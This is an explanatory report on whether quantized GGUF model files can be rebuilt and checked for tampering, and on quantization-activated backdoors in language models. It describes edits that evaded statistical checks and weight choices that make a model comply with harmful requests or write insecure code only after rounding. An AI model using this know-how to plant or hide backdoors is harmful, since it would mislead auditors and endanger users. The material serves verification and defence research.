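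Bartowski publishes the 0.8B model in 23 formats. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all of them on the PC, but none matched until they used the recipe instead of relying on the format's name alone. They also tried bartowski's version of Granite 4.2 3B, an IBM model with a different design, to see whether the problem was specific to Qwen. In its Q4_K_M file, 263 of 363 tensors matched from the card alone, and all 363 matched with the recipe, which again differed from the preset. The Q8_0 file needed no correction.

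These results are encouraging for recent files. The download contains the recipe, and the compiler setting has two values to try. Someone who knows this can rebuild such a file without the publisher's help if the weights and the matrix are available.

### The older release

The exception is the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, which bartowski made with an older release of llama.cpp, b3772. That release compiles the quantization code to use all the special instructions of the processor the compiler runs on, so the output can depend on the publisher's processor model, which nobody recorded. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of machine, compiler and contraction setting, and the best one reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors.

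They had the same trouble with a smaller model from the same release, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was not popular enough for the census. Four rebuilds gave three different files, and none matched the published one. Since honest rebuilds disagreed, the mismatch with bartowski's file is no sign of tampering. For some older files, the right build environment may be a particular compiler version on a particular kind of processor, and a verifier could try many combinations without finding it.

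### From the developer's checkpoint to the 16-bit file

All these rebuilds started from bartowski's own full-precision GGUF file, not from the developer's checkpoint, so they could not have revealed a change made when the checkpoint was converted to GGUF.

Liu and Tsai checked the first conversion for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They downloaded Qwen's checkpoint, ran the converter from the named llama.cpp release twice, and got an exact copy of bartowski's 16-bit file, including the metadata. A newer converter gave the same weights but different metadata. This conversion is easier to repeat, probably because converting to 16 bits involves no search for the best quantization step and no importance matrix.

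But this is one of the two models whose quantized file they could not reproduce. For the Qwen3.5 models, they matched the second step but did not test the first. So they did not follow the weights of any model in their trial all the way from the developer's checkpoint to the quantized download, though nothing in the results suggests that this would be hard for a recent release.

The trial is narrow in other ways. All the files came from one publisher, whom Liu and Tsai describe as a best case. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and llama.cpp had produced every file on an ordinary processor. The result of seven out of eight is not a reliable estimate for the other 194 repositories in the census, because some of their publishers use their own quantizers and at least 50 of the 198 repositories lack the weights or the matrix needed for a rebuild.

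### Nine exact matches in Ollama's library

Patodiya's study of Ollama first appeared in September 2026. Unlike the trial, a later revision of the study includes exact rebuilds that start from the developer's checkpoint. The rebuilt files come from another publisher. Patodiya was searching for broken models and used the rebuilds to find out why they were broken.

Patodiya tested 305 files, which were all the builds of up to 8 GB in Ollama's official library for 15 families of models that can write code. Each file first got 15 easy programming problems, which took about 30 seconds on one graphics card. If a file solved two or fewer while less compressed versions of the same model did well, it went on to the full set of 164 problems. Seven files reached that stage; six solved none of the problems and the other solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with no more than 4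 billion parameters.

Some of the failures were easy to see. When asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced a stream of unrelated words. The failure of one of the 3-bit versions was harder to spot. It wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what the function does, but left out the rest of the code.

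Ollama's metadata contained no trace of an importance matrix, so Patodiya converted the original checkpoints to GGUF and quantized them without one. The rebuilds of the four failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B matched Ollama's files in all 434 tensors. The rebuild of the failing version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini matched in all 197 after Patodiya set 32 of them to the 2-bit format used in Ollama's file instead of llama.cpp's current choice. Patodiya did not rebuild the other two failing models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, whose original weights can be downloaded only after accepting Meta's licence.

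Four versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, also matched in every tensor, bringing the total to nine. Patodiya matched the files without a record of Ollama's build environment, and probably with a newer release of llama.cpp than Ollama used, which is another sign that the census result understates what a determined outsider can do. It helped that Ollama had used no importance matrix, which left one less input to find. But Patodiya chose the files because they were broken, or closely related to broken ones, so nine out of nine is not an estimate of the match rate for the whole library.

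A verifier looking for tampering would rightly have cleared all nine files, although five solved none of the 164 problems. The verifier could not have predicted those failures from the recipe and would have had to run the files to find them. The same formats, also without a matrix, left the 1.5B model able to solve 13 to 15 of the 15 easy problems.

Patodiya also made two mistakes that a verifier could easily repeat. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared Ollama's broken files with bartowski's working versions of the same models, at the same nominal format, and wrongly concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective. Bartowski had used an importance matrix and Ollama had not, and only a rebuild with Ollama's recipe showed that nothing had gone wrong in the conversion. Later, the first comparison of the rebuilds reported that every one was different because it hashed the tensors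 in the order they appeared in the file. The tensors themselves were identical, and only their order differed.

Matching files can also mislead. Ollama's Phi file is byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads under unrelated names, and a third upload contains the same tensors. Someone who compared Ollama's file with one of these might take the match as independent confirmation, but all four could be copies of one person's work.

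### How Debian compares

Liu and Tsai compare their result of zero with Debian's rate of over 96%. The Debian figure comes from a stress test in which testers build each package twice under deliberately different conditions and check whether the results match.

In *Re: bits from the release team*, a message to Debian's developers, Gevers (2026) distinguishes this from a second test, which tries to recreate the packages Debian distributes. When Debian builds a package, it records the build environment in a `.buildinfo` file. The second test uses that record to rebuild the package and compares the result with the published one. Gevers notes that some people consider this the easy version, but it is the one that matters to users. It is also much closer to what a verifier of quantized models wants to do.

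Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports May 2026 results for the second test. The stress-test figures come from the Reproducible Builds project's pages for the next and current releases. All these results are for packages built for 64-bit PC processors.

| Debian release | Same result under varied conditions | Published package recreated |
|---|---:|---:|
| trixie (current) | 96.9% | 95.6% |
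| forky (next) | 95.4% | 97.2% |

Some parts of Debian do less well. For trixie's packages that run on any type of processor, the share recreated was 91.7%.

These percentages and the 0 of 198 measure different things. Debian's testers ran the builds and counted the matches, while the census counted how many publishers had recorded enough information to attempt a rebuild. Nobody has measured for GGUF files what Debian measures for its packages. Still, the difference in record-keeping affects users. People who download quantized models have no list of which ones have not been reproduced, whereas a Debian user can install a small program that lists the unreproduced packages on their computer. When Levsen ran it, it listed 60 out of 2,268.

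It took Debian more than a decade to get this far. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed, and names dates and times embedded in the files as the most common cause of differences, followed by the names of build directories. In quantized models, the differences are in the weights themselves, so nobody can simply strip them out. But Debian's developers had to deal with tens of thousands of separate packages, while most popular GGUF files come from one family of tools. A single change to llama.cpp's compiler settings could therefore make a large share of new files repeatable, though it wouldn't help with files already published.

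Debian has also started to enforce reproducible builds. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release, and that existing ones may not become less reproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions. By comparison, Ollama's library gave users neither the recipe nor any indication of whether anyone had tested a file, according to Patodiya. It was still serving the five rebuilt failures in October 2026.

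Some model publishers already keep better records. IBM's *gguf*, the public repository for converting its Granite models, contains the automated conversion workflows and, for many of the models, lists llama.cpp builds that have worked. A verifier could start with the listed build, which is b9850 for the Granite 4.2 language models, although IBM lists two builds for at least one older model. Whether IBM's own files can be rebuilt exactly is still untested, since the Granite files in Liu and Tsai's trial were made by bartowski.

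## If the rebuilt file differs, can honest variation be told from tampering?

If nobody can rebuild a program exactly, a reviewer can still check whether the rebuild is "semantically equivalent", meaning that the remaining differences should not affect how the program runs. For example, the published and rebuilt packages might contain different dates, or only one might include a `.gitignore` file, which lists files to leave out of a project's history. Wheeler recommends this check to people deciding whether to install a package whose developer offers no reproducible build.

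Wheeler assumes that the original source is benign and reasonably written, and asks only whether the published package is likely to have come from it. This assumption lets a verifier list the harmless differences in advance. For example, an attacker could hide a malicious program in a file named `.gitignore`, but it would do nothing unless the original program ran that file, which no sensible program does.

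Enge (2023), in *Introducing*, objected that these few vague words were not a definition. Taken strictly, they would require a general test of whether two programs behave identically, which is impossible, whereas comparing bits is easy. Wheeler (2025) conceded that "not expected" is a loose criterion.

A few differences between quantized files can be listed as harmless. Two files may store their tensors in a different order, record different paths to the importance matrix, or use different codes in a block whose step is zero. A verifier can check that such differences don't matter by restoring the weights from both files and confirming that they are all equal.

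If the restored weights differ, the verifier has no such list of harmless differences to consult. A reviewer knows what a date or a `.gitignore` file is for and that the program doesn't depend on it, but nobody can look up what a single weight is for, and almost every weight takes part in calculating the model's replies. The verifier can still check whether the differences look like those between two honest conversions.

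### Honest differences and random edits

Liu and Tsai compared honest variation with tampering in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. To measure honest variation, they made two Q4_K_M files on the same Apple computer, one with contraction and one without. When they restored the weights from both files, only 0.22% differed. Among those, the median difference was 0.014 times the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor.

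To imitate tampering, they moved randomly chosen 4-bit codes up or down by one. The median change was about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as large as the honest difference. Honest differences are mostly small because a slightly different step size shifts a weight by a fraction of a step, while an edited code moves it by a whole step. An attacker can't make each change smaller by editing fewer weights. Formats with more bits have finer steps, so the same edit moves a weight only 0.13 standard deviations in Q5_K and 0.06 in Q6_K.

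Some honest changes are large too, because a different step occasionally changes a code as well. About one in a hundred was 0.26 standard deviations or more. A single large change is therefore no evidence of tampering, so Liu and Tsai counted the weights in each tensor that had changed by more than 0.1.

They then looked for the detection floor, the smallest share of edited weights that this count could reliably separate from honest variation. To count as reliable, a randomly chosen tampered tensor had to have a higher count than a randomly chosen honest one at least 99% of the time, in each of five repetitions. For two builds on the Apple computer, the floor was 0.02% of weights in Q4_K, 0.05% in Q6_K, and 0.005% in both Q5_K and IQ4_XS.

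These floors apply to a verifier who knows which two environments to compare. Other pairs of environments produce larger honest differences:

| Q4_K files compared | Weights that differ by more than 0.1 |
|---|---:|
| Apple builds with and without contraction | 0.018% |
| The same comparison, with an importance matrix | 0.034% |
| A PC build using its processor's special instructions, and the contraction-free reference | 0.13–0.19% |
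| The published file and a rebuild with the same older release | 0.13% |

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce bartowski's published version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in any environment they tried. The published file differs from their rebuild by about as much as some honest files differ from one another. The number of differences is therefore some evidence against widespread random edits, but little evidence against a few carefully chosen ones.

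A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to tolerate the largest honest difference that might occur. Liu and Tsai set the limit for the whole model at 0.19%, the highest value among five honest pairs. With that limit, they detected every tampered model with random edits to at least 0.2% of its weights, and raised no false alarm on bartowski's file. But that file was the only honest one they had not used to set the limit, and all the comparisons involved one model family. Another compiler or processor could require a higher limit.

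### Room for two million edits

The model has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K format, so the 0.2% limit is roughly two million weights. If an attacker's untampered file would have been almost identical to the verifier's rebuild, the attacker could make nearly two million random one-step edits before exceeding the limit. That is about one edit for every 550 weights, or one in every two superblocks of 256 weights.

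Random edits on this scale probably wouldn't produce a useful backdoor, since they are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other. The figure is more useful as an estimate of how many deliberate edits an attacker could hide. A verifier who knows the two environments but can't recreate the publisher's can reduce that number to about 200,000. One who can recreate it can compare hashes, which would reveal any edit.

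Counting changed weights can also miss a few very large edits, so Liu and Tsai added a check on the largest change in the model. Among their honest Q4_K files, the largest change never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving one weight's code as far as the format allows produced a change of at least 2.40 standard deviations in every test. An attacker can avoid both checks only by making fairly small edits, and not too many of them.

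One way to evade the checks was to enlarge the shared steps, which moves many weights slightly without changing any codes. Increasing every step by 0.5% escaped every check but worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.29%. A 2% increase ruined the model, but the count for the whole model easily exposed it. Another way was to edit only weights whose steps are unusually small. About 4.7 million such edits escaped every check, but their combined size was only an eighth to a quarter of what the same number of random edits would produce.

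A targeted edit was more successful. Liu and Tsai chose small changes meant to make the model predict a particular next word, and the changes worked on two of the three short prompts tested. After "the opposite of hot is", for instance, the edited model's top prediction was "hot". No weight changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, and none of the three checks detected the edit: the count for each tensor, the count for the whole model, and the largest change.

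This shows that the size and number of changes are a poor guide to their effect. It doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve in this way, because it was not a hidden trigger and one of the three attempts failed. Judging changes by size is also a problem for a draft internet standard for AI models that, according to Liu and Tsai, records an error tolerance for each layer. A small targeted edit could stay within the tolerance. Liu and Tsai treat their statistics as a description of honest variation, not a defence, and recommend exact rebuilding instead.

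### Rebuilding a random sample

If an exact rebuild is possible but the model is large, a verifier might rebuild only part of it. Each superblock in a k-quant can be converted separately, so the verifier could reconvert a random sample of them and compare the bits.

Let N be the number of superblocks in the model, m the number that an attacker has altered, and k the number that the verifier checks. The chance of finding at least one altered superblock is:

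P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered superblocks. With ten superblocks, two of them altered, and a sample of three, 56 of the 120 possible samples are clean, so the verifier has a 53% chance of finding the tampering.

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million superblocks. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of them and the verifier wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. Liu and Tsai use two simple bounds to work out how many to check:

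- P is never greater than km/N, the average number of altered superblocks in a sample. The verifier therefore has to check at least 0.95 × N/m, or about 260,000.
- The chance of missing all the altered superblocks is at most e^(−km/N). Checking ln(20) × N/m, or about 810,000, is therefore enough.

The full formula gives a required sample of about 797,000 superblocks, or 3% of the model, which is close to the upper figure. A sample of 260,000 would have only a 62% chance of success.

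The required sample grows as the attacker alters fewer superblocks. Liu and Tsai cite research in which 25 or fewer targeted bit flips were enough to jailbreak a language model. If an attacker altered 25 superblocks, the verifier would have to check about 3 million, or 11% of the model, and if the attacker altered only one, the verifier would have to check 95% of the model.

Sampling also saves less work than it seems to. The verifier can avoid downloading the whole quantized file only if the publisher has committed to every superblock in advance through a tree of hashes. Proving that 260,000 to 810,000 superblocks belong to that tree takes 0.2 to 0.65 GB of hashes if each has its own proof. The verifier also needs authentic full-precision weights for the selected superblocks. If the developer signed a single hash for the entire release, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to confirm those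 weights.

### Checking the codes without repeating the search

Compiler researchers have a method, called translation validation, that doesn't require repeating the compilation. A separate program examines one source program and its translation and tries to prove that the two are equivalent, so nobody has to trust the compiler, however complicated or unreliable it is. *TorchProbe* (2023) contrasts this method with verified compilers, which come with a proof that they always translate correctly. Such proofs take a great deal of expert work, and developers have to update them whenever the compiler changes.

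Alive2 does this for LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that Alive2 turns the code before and after a transformation into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether the return values and memory contents agree. The solver may fail to reach an answer, which is consistent with Enge's point that equivalence is undecidable.

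Quantization seems well suited to this approach. Finding a good step takes a long search, but once the step is known, ordinary rounding gives only one correct code for nearly every weight. A verifier could take the step from the published file, divide the original weight by it, and check that the published code is the available code nearest to the result.

In the four-weight example with a step of 0.31/7, a file whose third code was 1 or 3 instead of 2 would fail. The verifier needs neither the importance matrix nor the publisher's compiler. If two computers computed different best steps, both files would pass, because each has the nearest codes for its own step. The verifier would only have to allow for weights almost exactly halfway between two codes, which computers may round differently.

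This check should work for Q4_K because its quantizer chooses the steps and offsets first, then rounds every weight to the nearest code. It would determine nearly all of the 1,024 bits that store a superblock's codes. It would also expose even a single random one-step edit, because the edited code would no longer be the nearest. Liu and Tsai did not try this check, so its false-alarm rate on real files is unknown.

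An attacker could still use the remaining 128 bits, which hold the steps and offsets. With a step of 0.0467, the third weight comes to just under 1.5 steps and gets the code 1, while the other codes stay at 7, -3 and -6. This file would pass even though the attacker chose the step to change that code. The total squared error rises from 0.0007 to 0.0012, so the verifier could also require the error to be close to the lowest achievable. But the verifier would again have to choose a tolerance, and would need the publisher's importance matrix, if one was used, to calculate the right total. An attacker would have much less freedom than with arbitrary codes, though it is hard to say whether it would still be enough for a backdoor.

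The check fails for methods that deliberately choose a code other than the nearest. In the GPTQ example, the second weight was 2.3 steps, but an honest run gave it the code 3 to make up for the rounding of the first. If the verifier accepted the codes on either side of each weight, some honest GPTQ files would still fail, because accumulated corrections can move a weight further than that. Files made by QURA would all pass, because it hides its trigger in the choice between rounding up and rounding down. Learned rounding has the same problem. For AWQ, the verifier would first need the scaling factors the publisher applied to the weights.

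A verifier could instead judge such methods by their overall error. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) derives guarantees on the mean-square error of methods that correct for errors from earlier layers, and checks part of the mathematics in the proof language Lean. But the average error can be very small even if the model behaves quite differently on a few rare inputs.

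### Proving a limit on the error

A proof that covered every input would rule out a hidden trigger without anyone having to explain individual codes. Researchers have produced similar proofs for small networks and limited sets of inputs.

In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) try to prove that, for every input in a small region around a given input, the outputs of the original and quantized networks differ by less than a chosen amount. Their program first calculates, layer by layer, a limit on how far apart the two networks could be. If that limit is too loose, the program translates both networks into a system of equations and inequalities for an optimisation solver.

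They tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, some that help aircraft avoid collisions and others that recognise handwritten digits. For 4-bit copies of the smallest digit network, the layer-by-layer calculation proved 88 of 150 proposed limits. For the largest, which has about 4 million parameters, it proved only one and averaged five minutes per attempt. Some of the unproved limits may have been false, but the trend is still discouraging for a language model with hundreds of times as many parameters.

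There are also theoretical reasons to expect difficulty. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a common type of simple network, checking whether two networks give the same top answer for every input in a given region is coNP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They could verify a weaker property, which takes the network's confidence into account, over larger parts of the input space.

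Language models use transformers, which are harder to analyse. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) attribute this difficulty to the complex calculations in transformers' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Existing methods have to approximate these calculations, so they often raise false alarms. The paper's method is more precise, but the researchers tested it on models that classify the sentiment of short texts.

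At a larger scale, *BlockCert* (2025) compares the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with a copy reassembled from separately extracted blocks. It combines the errors measured in each block into a limit on the whole model's error. The measurements come from a sample of prompts, and the limit depends on an assumption about the blocks that nobody can currently prove for real transformers. The paper states that it offers no formal guarantee for all inputs.

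### Comparing the answers

Without a proof, a verifier can run both models on the same inputs and compare their answers. Rane (2026) found this more informative than comparing their accuracy. For *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane converted four image classifiers and a sentence-sentiment model with four widely used tools, ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, then compared the converted models' decisions with the originals' on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

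All 34 strict conversions that kept the weights in 32 bits reproduced every decision, but conversions to 8 bits changed some. ONNX Runtime's main 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the decisions. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 of the original's mistakes while introducing 114 new ones. In a typical case with LiteRT, the original model gave "golden retriever" 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and the converted model reversed their order.

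Rane therefore proposed testing conversions on the inputs that the original model finds hardest to decide. Before making any conversions, Rane chose 200 probes for each model, taking the training inputs with the smallest gap between the top two answers. In all 46 conversions that had altered at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, the decision on at least one probe changed. No probe decisions changed in the 35 conversions that had altered none in the full test. When Rane used 200 random inputs instead, the test missed some of the conversions that had altered decisions.

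The probe set is an easy and effective way to find out whether a conversion has changed a model's ordinary decisions, at least for classifiers, but it is much less useful for finding out why. Two honestly made 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, calibrated on different images, classified 3.44% of the test images differently, so a publisher who had done nothing wrong would fail the probe test.

A copy with a hidden trigger could also match an honest copy's answers on all 200 probes. Rane chose probes on which small numerical errors are likely to change the decision. A trigger can override even a very confident decision, and an attacker has no reason to choose one that appears among ordinary training images.

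Testing more inputs helps only if some of them contain the trigger. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a converted model that differs from the original on 1% of inputs. A hundred random tests would reveal no difference 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a disagreement. The paper's program checks during testing whether there is enough evidence to accept or reject such a limit, and it can also return an inconclusive result. In 840 comparisons of original and compiled models, it accepted the 0.1% limit 817 times, rejected it 4 times and was inconclusive 19 times.

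Those results apply only to the distribution of inputs that the testers chose. If a trigger phrase appeared in one out of a billion ordinary prompts, the testers would need about three billion random prompts for a 95% chance of including it. An attacker could easily choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident. The backdoored model could then agree with the original on every ordinary prompt, and passing it would be the correct result for a test of those prompts.

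Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They consider a correct model and many altered versions, each of which gives a wrong answer only when a chosen part of the input contains a pattern specific to that version. An input can contain only one pattern in that place, so each test rules out at most one altered version. If the pattern is 40 bits long, there are 2^40 altered versions, and ruling them all out takes about a trillion tests.

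They showed that one extra attention component and six extra internal values are enough to build every altered version of a simplified kind of transformer. But a quantized copy normally keeps the original's structure, and they did not show that changing only the rounding would allow as many triggers. The theorem also applies only to testers who see nothing but a model's answers, while a verifier with both W and Q can also examine the weights.

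## Can an honest conversion still activate a hidden trigger?

An honest conversion can still activate a hidden trigger. If the supplier of W is malicious, the users of Q can end up with a malicious model even if the auditors, the quantizer and the verifier who rebuilds Q all do their work correctly.

In the simplest of these quantization-activated backdoors, quantization is the only trigger, and the quantized model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. An attacker can add a second trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt, that has no effect until someone quantizes the model.

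### Two models with the same quantized form

Suppose the four weights from the earlier example belong to a tiny model that either answers or refuses a harmful request. It adds the second weight to twice the third, and refuses if the result is negative. With the original weights, the result is -0.12 + 0.14 = 0.02, so the model complies. After quantization with a step of 0.31/7, the two weights become -0.133 and 0.089, so the result is 0.044 and the model still complies.

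This model would fail an audit. But the supplier can change the second weight to -0.15, which makes the full-precision result -0.01, so the model refuses. The new weight is 3.39 steps below zero, so it still rounds to -3.

| Second weight | Full-precision result | Stored codes | Quantized result |
|---:|---|---|---|
| -0.12 | 0.02 (complies) | 7, -3, 2, -6 | 0.044 (complies) |
| -0.15 | -0.01 (refuses) | 7, -3, 2, -6 | 0.044 (complies) |

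*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. Each weight can move within an interval without changing its quantized value, so the full-precision models with the same quantized form fill a box with one dimension per weight. The paper proves that two models in the same box can behave differently. The proof is to choose an input and a weight that affects the model's output on it, then move that weight within its interval.

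That shows only that some difference is possible, and it might be tiny. Only experiments can show whether a box is large enough to contain both a model that passes a safety audit and one that fails it.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, found that an honest conversion can activate a hidden trigger in image classifiers. They trained each model to classify images correctly at full precision, but to choose the attacker's label after quantization whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image.

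They tested three models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The square produced the attacker's label for 9% to 29% of images at full precision and for 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, the attack worked almost as well on two of the models but reached only 31% on the third. The researchers also made 40 classifiers with ordinary backdoors. Quantization changed those backdoors' success rates by only about 10 percentage points on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 4-bit jumps of 67 to 91 points.

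Hua Ma and colleagues published an attack on commercial quantization toolkits in the same year. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) says Ma's group argued that training a model to behave well in full precision and maliciously after quantization was unstable and often failed when both goals were trained at once. Ma's group instead produced a model that was malicious after quantization, then retrained the full-precision version to behave well while limiting how far its weights could move. Standard backdoor detectors had trouble flagging the resulting model.

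### Language models

Egashira's group applied the two-stage idea to language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted three simple formats, one 8-bit and two 4-bit, and designed each attack to work in all three.

One attack made models write insecure code once they were quantized. The original StarCoder-3b wrote code without the tested vulnerabilities 70.5% of the time. At full precision, the attacked version did so 82.6% of the time and also scored higher on a general programming test. In the three quantized formats, it did so only 3% to 7% of the time. A user comparing the full-precision models might well have chosen the attacked one for its security.

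GGUF's k-quants seemed harder to attack. A change to one weight can affect the codes of the others in its block, so an attacker can't calculate exact intervals. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals are good enough. They assumed that an honest third party would do the conversion, as is common for GGUF models. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B in Q4_K_M:

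| Measure | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Replies that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

General benchmarks did little to reveal the attack. In the insecure-code test, the attacked model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 65.7% at full precision and 64.6% in Q4_K_M. In a separate experiment, the researchers attacked the safety training of Qwen2.5-3B, and the resulting model complied with 8.0% of jailbreak attempts at full precision and 93.7% in Q4_K_M.

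The attack was less reliable against GPTQ. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of secure code fell from 96% to 43%, but the McDonald's attack had almost no effect.

Liu and Tsai ran the *Mind the Gap* code on a model with half a billion parameters, smaller than those in the published experiments, and did not get a working attack. A preliminary run on one model is only weak evidence that very small models are harder to attack.

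Several groups extended the threat in 2026. Dardini and colleagues attacked two English-to-Ukrainian translation models so that quantization would make them swap the terms for friendly and hostile forces. On 1,000 artificial military messages, neither model swapped any of these terms at full precision, but after quantization they swapped 56% to 85% of them. However, the attack lowered the full-precision models' scores on a standard measure of translation quality by five to six points, which a careful buyer might notice.

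*AGENTQ* (2026) applies quantization-activated attacks to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) points out that earlier attackers had to control either the whole model or the quantizer. Its attack needs only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load alongside a model they trust.

In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan and colleagues attacked the more sophisticated quantization methods that earlier attacks had failed to compromise. They add a few unusually large weights, called outliers, each of which can erase the effect of its neighbours by making them round to zero. For example, if the first of the four weights were 6.2 instead of 0.31, the step would be 0.89 and the other three would all round to zero.

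Other kinds of compression can activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained the language model Phi-2 to give an attacker's answer when a question contained a trigger word. The trigger worked 32% of the time in the full model and 99% of the time after they pruned the model, setting a fifth of its weights to zero.

These experiments leave little doubt that the attack is practical for models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They do not show how common it is, since the researchers built the malicious models themselves.

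### Why the rebuild matches

A rebuild of the altered tiny model matches the published codes because they are a faithful conversion of its weights. As Liu and Tsai point out, attestation doesn't help either, because the secure hardware would correctly certify that the conversion was honest.

Diverse double-compiling also passes a program whose source is malicious, so Wheeler requires someone to review the source. Here, auditors have reviewed W, but they studied how it behaves at 16 bits, while users run the rounded weights.

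A closer parallel is source code written to exploit a compiler bug. In *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015), Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr described a small change to `sudo`, the Unix program that lets authorised users run commands as administrator. The change was harmless under the rules of C, but a version of the Clang compiler with a known bug compiled it into a backdoor. A reviewer could read the source carefully and approve it, and anyone who rebuilt the program with the same compiler would get the same malicious executable.

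A different compiler without the bug would produce a harmless program, and fixing the bug would end the attack. Wheeler's central proof excludes this case by assuming that the compiler translates the source accurately. Quantization has no equivalent bug to fix, because a 4-bit format has to give many different weights the same code, and the quantizer does this as its developers intended.

The supplier of a malicious W can also blame rounding, just as whoever wrote the `sudo` change could blame the compiler. The excuse is plausible because Kadadekar found that honest quantization sometimes weakens a model's refusals.

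### Is the trigger in the audited weights?

An auditor who reports that W contains no trigger may be right in one sense, because the second version of the tiny model refuses the harmful request at full precision, and no test at that precision will make it comply.

Each full-precision weight is the sum of its restored value and a remainder. For example, a weight of -0.15 has a restored value of -0.133 and a remainder of -0.017. The restored values alone form the model that complies, and adding the remainders makes it refuse. Quantization removes the remainders. The full-precision weights W therefore contain the entire malicious model, together with a correction that hides it.

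If a standard quantizer turns W into a malicious model without an unusual recipe or importance matrix, the harmful behaviour is more accurately described as dormant in W than absent from it. The quantizer contains no information about the attack, and its developers may have finished it years before the attacker started, so the information must have come from W. This does not imply that every model is malicious. Adding the right list of numbers to a harmless model's weights can turn it into any harmful model of the same size, but the harmful behaviour then comes from the list.

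The rebuild cannot detect the attack, but it can help investigators decide where to look if Q misbehaves. If Q doesn't match the rebuild, they should suspect the conversion first. If it does match, the publisher of Q probably did nothing wrong, and investigators should look at W and the importance matrix. They would still have to find out whether the supplier intended the change or rounding caused it by accident.

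### Testing the quantized file

The most direct remedy is to audit Q as well as W. Egashira's group recommended this in 2024 to users and to sites such as Hugging Face, where they found no such testing. Such an audit would have exposed the group's own attacks, which affected replies to ordinary prompts, but only if it tested for the right behaviour. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests wouldn't reveal that it writes insecure code.

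They also have to test the format that people will use. Dardini and colleagues designed an attack for an 8-bit format, then converted the attacked translation models to other formats:

| Model | 8-bit format the attack targeted | NF4 (4-bit) | FP4 (4-bit) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NLLB-200 | 84% | 46% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | about 6% |

The figures are the shares of friend-or-foe terms that the models swapped. A tester who tried only FP4 would have seen a small problem in NLLB-200 and might have missed how serious it was in NF4, even though both formats use 4 bits.

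Auditing several formats makes an attacker's work harder, but it doesn't guarantee detection. *Mind the Gap* attacked nine GGUF formats of Llama 3.1 8B at once. The share of secure code fell from 100% at full precision to between 11% and 44%, depending on the format. Testing any one of the nine would have revealed the problem, but an attacker who targeted a single format would be harder to catch. Auditing every format can also mean testing many files, such as bartowski's 23 versions of one small model.

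Auditors don't need to know whether an attack or accidental rounding effects made a quantized model fail a safety test, because users should avoid the model either way. If it passes, the auditors can publish its hash, and anyone with the same file can rely on their results. Developers can avoid a difference between the audited model and the one people run by releasing the low-bit weights as the official model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, provided that nobody quantizes them again.

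Auditing Q is much less useful if the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input, like the white square in Hong's experiments, because that trigger would be no easier to find than any other hidden trigger.

### Repairing the conversion

Some defences change the weights or how they are rounded so that the backdoor doesn't appear. Defenders can use them without knowing whether an attack has taken place, though some of these methods need tuning.

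The simplest defense is to add a small random number to each weight before quantizing it. This pushes some weights across a rounding boundary and can break up the set of codes an attacker prepared. When Egashira's group tried it on an attacked Phi-2 in 2024, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code in the 8-bit version from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss of programming ability. A tenth as much noise raised it to only 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model. In the 2025 experiments, the best amount varied from one model to another, and the researchers could not calculate it in advance. Noise also failed to remove the white-square backdoor from one of Hong's classifiers.

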